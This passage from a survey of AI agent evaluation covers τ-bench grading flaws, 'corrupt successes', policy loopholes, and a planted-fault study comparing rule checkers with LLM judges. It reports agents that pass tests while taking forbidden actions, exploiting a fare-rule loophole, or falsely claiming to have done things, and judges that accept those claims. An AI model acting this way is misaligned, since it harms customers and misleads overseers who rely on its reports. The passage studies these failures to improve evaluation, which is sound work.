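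*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. It passes the same tasks in every trial, so its pass^k stays at these values for any k. On the airline tasks, this agent would have ranked above GPT-4o.

A required text helps only if an agent is unlikely to produce it by accident. One task requires just the text "4", which an agent can supply by printing all the data it finds. The simulated customer can also cause accidental passes. Cao and colleagues found trials in which the customer confirmed an action and sent the stop signal in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action, but the grader still recorded a success.

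Tasks that call for a refusal still belong in the benchmark, because without them an agent that grants every request would look good. But they make the total score harder to interpret. If an agent scores 50% on the airline tasks (25 of 50) and passes all 19 that a do-nothing agent passes, it has solved only 6 of the other 31. Reporting the two groups separately, or printing the do-nothing score beside the agent's, would show this.

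### The right records after a broken rule

*Soteria* (2026) describes a trial in which a customer asked an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown. *Soteria* counts both the upgrade and the missing check as violations, but the benchmark gave the agent full credit because cancellation was the expected action.

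Most of the rules in τ²-bench's airline policy are hard to verify from stored records. *PolicyGuard* (2026) splits the 167-line policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier look-up, neither of which changes the database.

The same limitation affects studies that use the benchmark's grades to find out which mistakes matter. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of actions in each trial with the number in a correct solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed the database cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing look-up cut them by 19%. Part of this difference comes from the grading method, since a grader that compares databases can't penalise a skipped look-up unless it leads to a wrong change. The smaller figure therefore doesn't show that skipping an eligibility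 check is harmless.

Cao and colleagues measured how often a pass hides a violation. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then acted as judge, with access to the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript. It checked six things:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether its statements about the policy were true
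- whether it did what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported prices, dates and other data correctly
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

They call a trial a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark but fails at least one of these checks. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain.

| Domain and model | Success rate | Success without violations | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
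|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

In retail, Mistral led Kimi by 7 points on the benchmark's own score but trailed by 11 after the extra checks.

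These figures depend on the judge. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of its assessments by hand and confirmed 89.3% of them. They also read all 131 airline trials it had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with about 94% to 95% of its verdicts for each model. Some false alarms were over wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". But reading only the trials that the judge flagged can't show how many violations it missed. GPT-5 was also grading its own trials, so the table makes it look better than it should if it missed more faults in them than in other models' trials.

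The violations differ in seriousness, although any one of them is enough to make a success corrupt. Forbidden actions made up only 24% to 35% of the airline violations, and most of the others were false statements about the policy or the customer's data. This means that roughly one in ten of GPT-5's airline successes involved a forbidden action. Im cites a similar result from Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the airline database broke the policy even though the final state was correct. A company deciding whether to use an agent should count forbidden actions separately from inaccurate explanations, because they need different remedies.

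### Good solutions that the answer key rejects

In Anthropic's example, Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task by using a policy loophole. A final-state check cannot credit a better solution, because it treats any difference from the expected records as a failure.

Whether the model should have passed depends partly on whose interests the policy protects. The customer gains from a loophole, but an airline that restricts its cheapest tickets may not want its agent to find ways around the restriction. In *Soteria*'s example, the upgrade before the cancellation also exploited the eligibility rules, and the researchers counted it as a violation.

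In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found that the written policy supports more than one answer in seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. For example, one clause forbids changes to basic economy flights, while another lets any customer change cabin. The policy doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. An agent could reasonably try this or refuse, but the answer key accepts only one of these choices.

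Another clause lets the agent offer compensation for a delay after confirming the facts and "changing or cancelling" the reservation. Agents generally took this to mean that a customer who keeps the booking gets nothing, but the answer key still included a certificate. On one of these tasks, three models failed all 12 trials. Anthropic advises treating a task like this one, which no agent ever passes, as probably broken.

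Cuadron and colleagues found the same kind of answer in the original τ-bench and classed it as a plain error because they read the policy as forbidding the certificate. Cao considers both readings defensible, but on either view an agent that withholds the certificate should not fail.

The seven tasks lowered GPT-5's score more than Kimi's or Mistral's. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its trials on them and 64.5% on the other airline tasks, while Kimi and Mistral each scored only about 5 points lower on the seven tasks than on the others. These differences are rough estimates because each model had only 28 trials on the seven tasks. Leaving the tasks out raises GPT-5's airline score from 60.0% to 64.5% and the other two models' scores by less than a point, so GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

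### What the repairs changed

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every task in the original benchmark by hand. They estimated that inconsistencies and wrong answers capped the achievable score at roughly 70% for airline and 92% for retail. The instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two cards and the answer key accepted only one.

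Their corrected version, τ-bench Verified, has clearer instructions and new answers, and it accepts more than one result where the policy allows it. In one booking, the agent can register either no bags or three free ones. The team then ran three models on both versions, three times each.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, Verified | Retail, original | Retail, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
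| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 rose from last place to first on the airline tasks. Its gain of almost 34 points is far too large to be due to chance. Its 7-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is less certain, because 50 tasks give a wide margin of error even with three runs.

A Princeton leaderboard removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and excludes those with wrong answers, policy contradictions, unclear descriptions or impossible dates. The highest accuracy on these tasks is 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on the full set, according to *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*. The smaller set has more reliable answers, but each task counts for almost 4 percentage points.

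Other repairs expanded what the grader checks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) says that in τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, the agent must leave the right database and also tell the customer all the essential information. The second requirement catches a silent agent whenever the task specifies something the customer needs to hear. It doesn't cover everything else the agent might say, such as an invented rule.

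τ³-bench includes corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. Cao counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that he had found to be ambiguous. However, the changes affect the customers' instructions and the expected answers, and leave the policy as it was. Two tasks now have opposite answers to the question of whether a customer may upgrade before changing a flight. The customers' instructions settle the matter in each case, but anyone who writes a new task under the same policy will face the same ambiguity.

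Corrections also make old and new scores hard to compare. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, regraded 800 stored airline trials using the revised criteria from one τ²-bench release. The verdict changed in 77 trials, some to pass and others to fail. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks.

Liu also found that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had recorded ungraded trials as failures. On 41 airline tasks, a general-purpose harness trailed one written for τ-bench by 13 points. The general harness often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering the signal that starts the grader, so the grader ran on only 51% of its trials. When Liu graded the rest, the general harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, closing the gap.

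Most of that gain came from tasks where the right answer was to leave the database alone, so the correction gave the general harness the same easy passes that the other harness already had. On tasks that required a change, the general harness's score rose from 28% to 33%. Publishing the share of trials that the grader scored, as Liu recommends, would have exposed the problem immediately.

### When the final state is enough

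Cao found two gaps in the retail policy as well, but neither affected a task, because the retail tools enforce the rules. Once an agent modifies an order, for example, the order's status changes and the tools reject further changes. The airline's tools don't check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, so the agent has to.

A developer can use this to make a final-state check more informative. In the kettle example, if the refund tool can't run until the identity check has succeeded, a refund in the payments table proves that the check took place, and the evaluator doesn't need to search the trajectory for it. This works for rules about actions, but a tool can't stop an agent from misquoting the refund policy, which is one reason corrupt successes were common in retail too.

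A final-state check is enough to rank models by whether they complete a task if someone has audited the answers and the same version of the grader scored every model. It also suits regression tests. For debugging, it shows which record is wrong but not which step made it wrong.

Before a company lets an agent serve customers, it should also check each required step that the database does not record and the tools do not enforce. These may include confirming the customer's identity, getting consent before a charge, or stating a fee correctly. If skipping a step would be unacceptable in practice, an agent that skips it should fail the trial even when the final records are right.

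The final-state check usually can't grade live conversations, because nobody has written down the correct final database state for a real customer's request. A company can still test the agent on prepared tasks, but to grade live conversations it needs rules that apply to any trajectory, a judge, or people who read a sample.

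## A support desk with planted faults: rules, reply-only judges and step judges

Trajectory checks and step judges both grade an agent's steps, but they miss different faults. A researcher simulated a support desk and planted one known fault in each of 300 runs to measure which faults each method catches.

### Comparing a run with a reference path

Suppose the reference path for the kettle refund has five steps: check the customer's identity, look up the order, check that it is eligible for a refund, refund $40, and send a confirmation. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation of an evaluation service, defines several ways to compare an agent's calls with such a path:

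- Exact match requires the same calls in the same order, with nothing added.
- In-order match requires every call on the path in the right order, but allows extra calls.
- Any-order match requires every call on the path and ignores the order. It also allows extra calls.
- Precision is the share of the agent's calls that are on the path.
- Recall is the share of the path's calls that the agent made.

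Another measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for planning tool calls, divides this number by the length of the longer sequence, so the score ranges from 0 for identical sequences to 1.

The table shows these measures for four runs that depart from the reference path. The last column shows a rule that checks whether an eligibility check came before the refund. The rule doesn't need a reference path.

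| What the agent did differently | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall | Edit distance | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also read the refund policy before checking eligibility | fail | pass | pass | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 | pass |
| Looked up the order before checking identity | fail | fail | pass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | pass |
| Checked eligibility only after the refund | fail | fail | pass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | fail |
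| Never checked eligibility | fail | fail | fail | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | fail |

None of the path measures separates the harmless change in the second row from the violation in the third. Edit distance even puts the run that skipped the eligibility check closer to the path than the run that looked up the order first. These measures weight all calls equally, whereas the rule tests only what the shop cares about.

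The results also depend on how strictly the code compares arguments. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, lets the evaluator require identical arguments, allow additional ones, or compare only tool names. If the code compares only tool names, a refund of $400 matches a reference refund of $40.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) uses exact matching by default. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* recommends exact matching for enforcing a specific path and any-order matching for cases such as an agent that runs five searches in no required order. The guide says trajectory matching in general suits regression tests and workflows with a prescribed order. In a regression test, even a harmless change in the agent's calls may be worth checking.

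Some tools accept more than one path. In *AuditKIT*, an evaluator can list several valid routes, and the code scores the run against the one that fits best. Its developers call this an optimistic measure because the code picks the route after the run. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, merges two or more passing runs of a task into a tree in which every branch counts as an acceptable path. Both approaches reject fewer good runs, but if one of the runs used to build a tree passed despite skipping a required check, the tree may accept the omission.

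### Planting one fault in a correct run

An evaluator needs runs with known faults to find out what a grader misses. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* creates them without human labels by breaking correct runs on purpose.

The simulated desk has seven tools, which find a customer, look up an order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case to a person and send a reply. The customer asks for a refund in all six scenarios. In two of them the refund is due, either in full or minus a restocking fee. In the other four the agent should escalate, because the deadline has passed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else or the shop has already refunded it.

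The refund tool doesn't enforce the procedure. It pays out even if nobody has checked whether the order is eligible, so a run can break the rules and still end with the right payment. τ-bench's retail tools, by contrast, reject many forbidden actions.

A fixed script produces the correct runs. It finds the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and replies. To make each faulty run, a program changes one step of a correct run, called the clean parent, and executes the calls again so that the tools' results match the altered calls.

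| Fault | The edit | Final outcome | Reply to customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | right | unchanged |
| Invented argument | asks for the policy of a product that doesn't exist | right | unchanged |
| Skipped precondition | refunds the full price without checking eligibility | right, unless a fee was due | unchanged |
| Ignored observation | refunds the full price although a fee was due | wrong | unchanged |
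| Early stop | stops before refunding or escalating | wrong | changed |
| Unsupported claim | adds an invented promise to the reply | right | changed |

Mohammadi calls a fault loud if the run ends with the wrong refund or escalation, and silent if it ends with the right one. The wording of the reply doesn't affect this label. There are 50 faults of each planted type, and in total 125 are loud and 175 are silent. Another 100 clean runs bring the total to 400 runs.

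A loud fault may not be visible to the customer. For example, when the agent ignores a restocking fee, it pays out too much, but the reply still states the correct amount because the program leaves the original reply in place.

### Flagging faults without detecting them

Five graders assessed all 400 runs. One is code that checks eight rules, such as requiring a passing eligibility check before any refund and requiring every argument to appear in the request or an earlier result. The other four use language models. A reply-only judge and a step judge both run on Qwen2.5 14B, and another step judge runs on Llama 3.1 8B. The last grader takes a majority vote of three step-judge verdicts from the 14B model. Both models can run on a single workstation.

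| Grader | Silent faults flagged | Loud faults flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 43% | 100% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Reply-only judge, 14B | 45% | 84% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Step judge, 14B | 77% | 98% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Step judge, 8B | 98% | 100% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Vote of three, 14B | 76% | 96% | 1% | +0.81 |

Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that a grader flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. Let n be the number of pairs, a the number in which the grader flags only the faulty run, and b the number in which it flags only the parent:

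paired discrimination = (a − b) / n

A perfect grader scores +1. A grader that flags everything or flags at random scores 0, because its flags don't depend on whether the fault is present.

The reply-only judge flagged 74% of the refunds made without an eligibility check, but it could not detect the missing check. Each of those replies is identical to the reply of its clean parent, so the judge received the same prompt for both and gave the same verdict. Its paired discrimination on this fault is therefore zero.

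The 74% arises because the judge tends to flag refunds whether or not they are correct. It flagged 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of the 17 correct refunds with a fee, but none of the 50 correct escalations for late, non-refundable or misattributed orders. Skipped checks can occur only where a refund is due, so they were planted in the cases where the judge raises most of its false alarms.

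For the same reason, subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate still overstates how well it detects faults. The judge flagged 61% of all faults and 33% of all clean runs, a difference of 0.28. Comparing each fault with its own parent reduces the difference to 0.16, because many of the faults are in refund scenarios. Separating loud from silent faults doesn't solve the problem either. The judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but the paired differences are only 0.39 and 0.05. These differences come entirely from the two faults that change the reply, early stops (0.66) and unsupported claims (0.16).

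The 14B step judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. It also caught 48 of the 50 early stops. It was weaker on the reply itself, catching only 9 of the 50 invented promises. Eight of those nine were the same sentence, an offer of a €10 voucher. The other 42 promises used three different sentences, such as one saying a courier would collect the item the next morning, and the judge caught only one of them.

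In one run, the agent ended its reply by claiming it had cancelled a subscription, though no tool result showed this. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 explanations for passing such runs, the judge mentioned the invented content and accepted it.

A separate check of the reply might help, although Mohammadi did not test one. ADK includes a judge that splits the reply into sentences and checks whether the instructions, the user's request and the tool results support each one.

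The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85, about what any grader would get by flagging every run, because three quarters of the runs were faulty. The judge's choice of step was more informative, since it named the step containing the planted fault in 222 of its 297 correct flags.

Voting took about 30 seconds per run instead of 10, with no measurable gain. A vote corrects errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but here the errors mostly repeated. For 32 of the 42 unsupported claims that the vote missed, none of the three verdicts flagged the run.

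The eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. They missed invented promises because no rule checks the reply, and they missed wrong tools because no rule requires the agent to read the policy. They raised no false alarms on the clean runs, but this was guaranteed because the script that produced those runs satisfies all eight rules.

### What the judge sees and what it is told to do

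The two 14B judges receive different instructions as well as different evidence. The reply-only judge is told to report a fault only if the reply gives a reason to, while the step judge is told to check every step. Mohammadi published predictions, then ran all four combinations of instructions and evidence to separate their effects. These runs included every fault's clean parent, 141 clean runs in total.

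| What the judge sees | What it is told to do | Clean runs flagged | Paired, reply unchanged | Paired, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

If a judge sees only the request and the reply, no instruction can help it detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. This follows from the design of the experiment and holds however capable the model is. It does not apply to a judge that can query the database.

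When the judge is given the steps, its instructions also affect what it flags. Even when told to judge only the reply, it flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated look-ups. The last two faults do no visible harm, and the judge tended not to flag them unless told to check each step.

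Seeing the steps made no clear difference to the judge's score on faults that changed the reply. When told to check each step, the judge scored +0.53 with the steps and +0.49 without them, a difference well within the margin of error.

The new runs also showed how unstable recall can be. They used the same model and prompts as before, but a newer version of the software that runs the model. On the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge's recall fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and its paired discrimination was zero both times. The step judge gave the same verdict as before on 392 of the 400 runs.

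### When only 5% of runs are faulty

Three quarters of the runs in this test are faulty. A working agent should fail far less often, which changes how much a flag is worth. Let r be the grader's recall, f its false-alarm rate and b the share of runs that are faulty (the base rate). The precision of its flags is

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and makes a fault in 50 of them. The reply-only judge flags about 31 of the 50 faulty runs and about 314 (33%) of the 950 correct ones, so only 9% of its flags are right. Its precision on the test set is 85% because that set has so few correct runs to flag by mistake.

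The 14B step judge flags about 43 of the 50. If its false-alarm rate is zero, its precision is 100%. It raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate extends to 3.6%. At that rate, it would also flag 34 correct runs, and its precision would fall to about 55%. The vote of three raised one false alarm in 100, which is enough to lower its precision to 82%.

A team that wants to rely on a judge's flags should therefore test it on many correct runs. If 5% of runs are faulty, the step judge's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.5% to reach 90% precision. Establishing this with the same type of confidence interval would take roughly 740 correct runs with no false alarms.

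### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults show what a grader can catch, but not how often agents commit each fault. Mohammadi also ran Qwen2.5 14B as the agent on 60 requests. The rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the fault was that the agent stopped early. Ten of these runs were in the scenario where the shop had already refunded the order, and three were in the one where the order belonged to someone else.

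On these runs, the step judge caught only 6 of the 13 natural early stops, although it caught 44 of the 50 planted ones in the same session. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent an answer that read like a resolution. The planted stops are easier to recognise because they always end with "I am looking into this and will get back to you". The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 natural stops, but it also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, while the step judge flagged 4.

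On this small sample, the step judge has no clear advantage. The reply-only judge's flag rate was 46 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on other runs, compared with 38 points for the step judge. Early stops change the reply, so the reply-only judge does best on this type of fault. The same model both ran the agent and judged it, and the labels don't mark wrong tools or unsupported claims.

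Another artefact of the planted faults is that in 75 runs the agent refunds the full price, but the reply states the lower, authorised amount. When Qwen2.5 was the agent, it stated the amount it had actually paid in all 20 of its refund replies. The mismatch gives a step judge an extra clue that a real run would not contain.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tests whether the results depend on one support desk and two small models. It applies the same paired design to health records in MedAgentBench, where agents retrieve laboratory results and order drugs, tests and referrals. The experiment has 416 planted faults, such as a tenfold overdose or an order for the wrong patient, and six judges with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Most of the clean runs came from real agents instead of a script.

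The main finding held. Judges given only the final answer had a paired discrimination of about zero on faults that left that answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. With the full trajectory, average paired discrimination over all faults was +0.75. An 8B judge reached +0.67 with 13% false alarms, so size alone does not explain why the 8B judge failed at the support desk.

Ghafouri also varied how much of the trajectory the judges saw. When they saw the agent's tool calls but not the results, they still flagged about 40% of the correct runs. Adding the results reduced this to 7%. Adding the agent's own reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at detecting misreported laboratory values, the hardest fault for them. In nine of 40 sampled verdicts that passed a run, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but did not count this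 as an error, as also happened with the invented promises.

Rules and judges missed different faults. The rule-based checker caught every skipped laboratory check but no wrong codes for drugs, tests or referrals, while a majority of the judges caught all the wrong codes. The checker alone caught 71% of the planted faults, the judges alone 87%, and the two together 97%. The experiment can't measure the checker's false alarms, because every clean run had to pass the checker to be included. Ghafouri estimates that the best judge alone would have a precision of 63% if 5% of runs are faulty, and 25% if only 1% are.

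*BabelJudge* plants faults to test a different type of judge, one that compares two runs and picks the better. It defines nine ways to damage a correct trajectory, including wrong arguments, swapped tools, calls to nonexistent tools, missing steps and altered tool results. Another repeats steps to test whether the judge prefers longer runs. The judge sees the original and the damaged run together, once in each order, and should choose the original both times.

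This design suits an evaluator who wants to rank two agents. It doesn't measure how often a judge would flag a correct run shown alone, because one of the two runs is always worse. A judge that flags every refund could still pick the better of two runs. *BabelJudge* has not yet reported results for agent runs. On ordinary English text answers, a 7B judge preferred the original 82% of the time, but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the pairs. Anyone who uses such a judge on trajectories should show it each pair in both orders.

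### Whether to grade the steps or the result

Anthropic objects to requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer did not expect. The support desk tests this objection. After finding that the eight rules missed every wrong-tool fault, Mohammadi wrote a ninth, which requires the script's exact order of steps. It caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real agent runs that had passed the other rules and ended in the right outcome.

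The clean runs could not expose this problem because the rule was copied from the script that generated them. A team that tests a trajectory check only on its own reference runs will make the same mistake.

Of the 27 flagged runs, 25 escalated the case more than once, 17 escalated without checking eligibility, and 2 looked up the customer twice (some did more than one of these). A looser version of the rule, which allows extra calls, still flagged the 17 that skipped the eligibility check. Whether those 17 are false alarms depends on what the shop wants. Its written procedure requires the check "before moving any money", and escalating a case doesn't move money. If the order record already shows a refund, the check may add nothing. But a shop that wants a recorded decision for every refusal would count the omission as a fault.

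A skipped look-up is harder to excuse in a hospital, because an agent that guesses correctly for one patient may harm another whose result is different. Among 587 agent runs that MedAgentBench's grader passed, Ghafouri's checker flagged nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but never retrieved the laboratory result that would justify the decision. The same grader passed all 38 runs in which a required laboratory check had been deliberately deleted.

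The main argument for grading steps is that an agent can finish a task while breaking rules that were part of it, as in the passing τ-bench runs that Cao and colleagues classed as corrupt. Anthropic's position allows for such grading. Its example of a refund test requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation, but it doesn't prescribe their order.

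In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google's Mullen and Gunderman (2026) base the choice of check on the complexity of the task. For a simple task with one best solution, they recommend a strict check for a particular action, such as running the tests before declaring the work finished. For complex tasks, they advise against a rigid sequence and prefer checks of the outcome or a judge. This is sensible for coding agents, but complexity is a poor guide to which steps are compulsory, because a long and unpredictable support conversation can still include an identity check that the agent must never skip.

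*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited four tool-calling benchmarks and found both wrongful fails and wrongful passes. Three experts reviewed 496 runs and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. One cause was "trajectory lock-in", where code ties success too closely to an expected path. In contrast, one τ²-bench run passed although the agent had handed the customer to a human without making the two returns requested. LiveMCPBench, which uses a judge instead of code, had the highest error rate, at 31%, and 23 repetitions with the same agent gave scores between 58% and 77%.

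The rules for the kettle refund can be narrow. They should require the identity and eligibility checks before the payment, but let the agent look up the customer and the purchase in either order. Checking the promises in the reply requires a judge that compares them with the tool results, and the evaluator should test that judge on correct replies as well as false ones.

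## Agents that operate websites and apps: judging success from screens

At the simulated support desk, a judge could read every tool call and its result as text. Many agents instead use the same screens as people. At each step the agent receives a screenshot or a text description of the page, then clicks, types or scrolls. The evaluator often has only screenshots from which to judge whether the agent succeeded.

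### Why code checks are hard to write

WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, runs its own copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Depending on the task, its grading code checks the agent's answer, the final web address or the content of a page. Such code can reject good work because many requests have several acceptable results. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answers correctly in a full sentence but fails because the rule accepts only the park's name.

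On live websites, the right result can change after someone writes the check. Products sell out, and site operators add login walls or block automated browsers. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore give each run two scores. The process score measures how well the agent worked, and the outcome score records whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login wall gets full process credit but fails on outcome.

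Some requests refer to the screen itself, such as opening the product in the second row and second column of a page. On someone else's website, the evaluator usually can't query the database to see what the agent changed.

Checking success with code works better when the evaluator controls the machine. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a desktop computer, and its scripts check the computer's final state. According to Steel.dev, people solved 72.36% of the tasks in the original study and the best early model solved 12.24%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on a revised version of the benchmark in August 2026.

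Even these scripts reject correct runs. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), people read every run by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that the revised scripts had passed, and found no false passes. But among the runs the scripts had failed, one annotator found 37 that were correct and another found 35. In one, the agent had used shell commands instead of the graphical interface. In another, it had added a spreadsheet column at position D, while the script checked only column C. On a benchmark of 369 tasks, 35 wrongful rejections would lower an agent's score by about 9 percentage points.

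### AgentRewardBench: rules that undercount, judges that overcount

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, across five web benchmarks. Six researchers who study web agents labelled the runs as successes or failures. Two people labelled each run in a subset, and they agreed 89.3% of the time.

The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, but the experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes the rules gave. The 12 judges made the opposite error, passing runs that the experts considered failures. A judge using GPT-4o passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but the experts agreed with only 69.8% of its passes, and no other judge did better on that measure. The judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures don't describe what current models can do.

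In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, and the judge described this as a purchase. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

The table shows the four agents' success rates on WebArena according to each type of grader.

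| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's success rate, and the rules understated it. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o 9 points ahead. The judge reversed the order because it overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by only 8.

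The expert labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts had labelled as successes and considered 8 to be failures under their own guidelines. With so few runs, the 95% interval for that share is 14% to 44%. If the experts were too generous, the rules missed fewer real successes than the 55.9% figure implies, and even more of the judges' passes were wrong.

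### What the judge is given

Evaluators have to decide which parts of a run to show the judge.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | the final page | anything the agent finished earlier that is no longer in view |
| Screenshots from the whole run | intermediate results and confirmation messages | a small detail among dozens of images, and anything the screen never displayed |
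| Text of the interface | labels, values and page structure | layout and pictures |
| List of actions | what the agent clicked and typed | whether the action worked |
| Agent's reasoning and reply | its intentions, and its answer to a question | the truth, if its claims are false |

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these choices on agents that operate Android phones. They collected 931 runs by four agents, covering 289 tasks and 59 apps from six existing benchmarks. Two to four graduate students labelled each run independently. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. About 53% of the runs succeeded.

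The team tested 30 judges by combining six judge methods with five models. Their accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge used Gemini 3 Flash with a simple method that the team had designed for comparison. This method gives the model the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots spread over the run. The instructions in the prompt are to grade the outcome instead of the path, to count a task as completed even if the agent completed it midway through the run, to accept mistakes that the agent corrected, and to be neither too strict nor too lenient.

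With GPT-5-mini, the simple method reached 90.8%, statistically tied with a method from the SPA-Bench benchmark at 90.6%. The simple method used 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 21,900 for the SPA-Bench method. None of the five existing methods was significantly more accurate than the simple one on any model.

The number of screenshots mattered most. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy was 83.8% when the judge saw only the last screenshot, 89.6% with eight, and 90.8% with 48. Allowing 192 screenshots at a lower resolution reduced accuracy to 86.7%. Only 12 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so nearly all of that loss must have come from the lower resolution.

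When the judge already had three screenshots, adding the interface's text changed accuracy by less than half a point. Adding the agent's reasoning raised accuracy by 1.6 points with GPT-5-mini but did not raise it with Qwen2.5-VL. Lù and colleagues also found little benefit from combining sources. In their test with GPT-4o mini, 64.5% of the runs the judge passed had actually succeeded when it saw the final screenshot, compared with 62.1% when it also received the page's text.

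The prompt can also matter. One existing method shows the judge the last screenshot and the text of the interface. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it was 7 points less accurate than the simple method given only that screenshot. With Gemini and Claude, the two methods were statistically tied.

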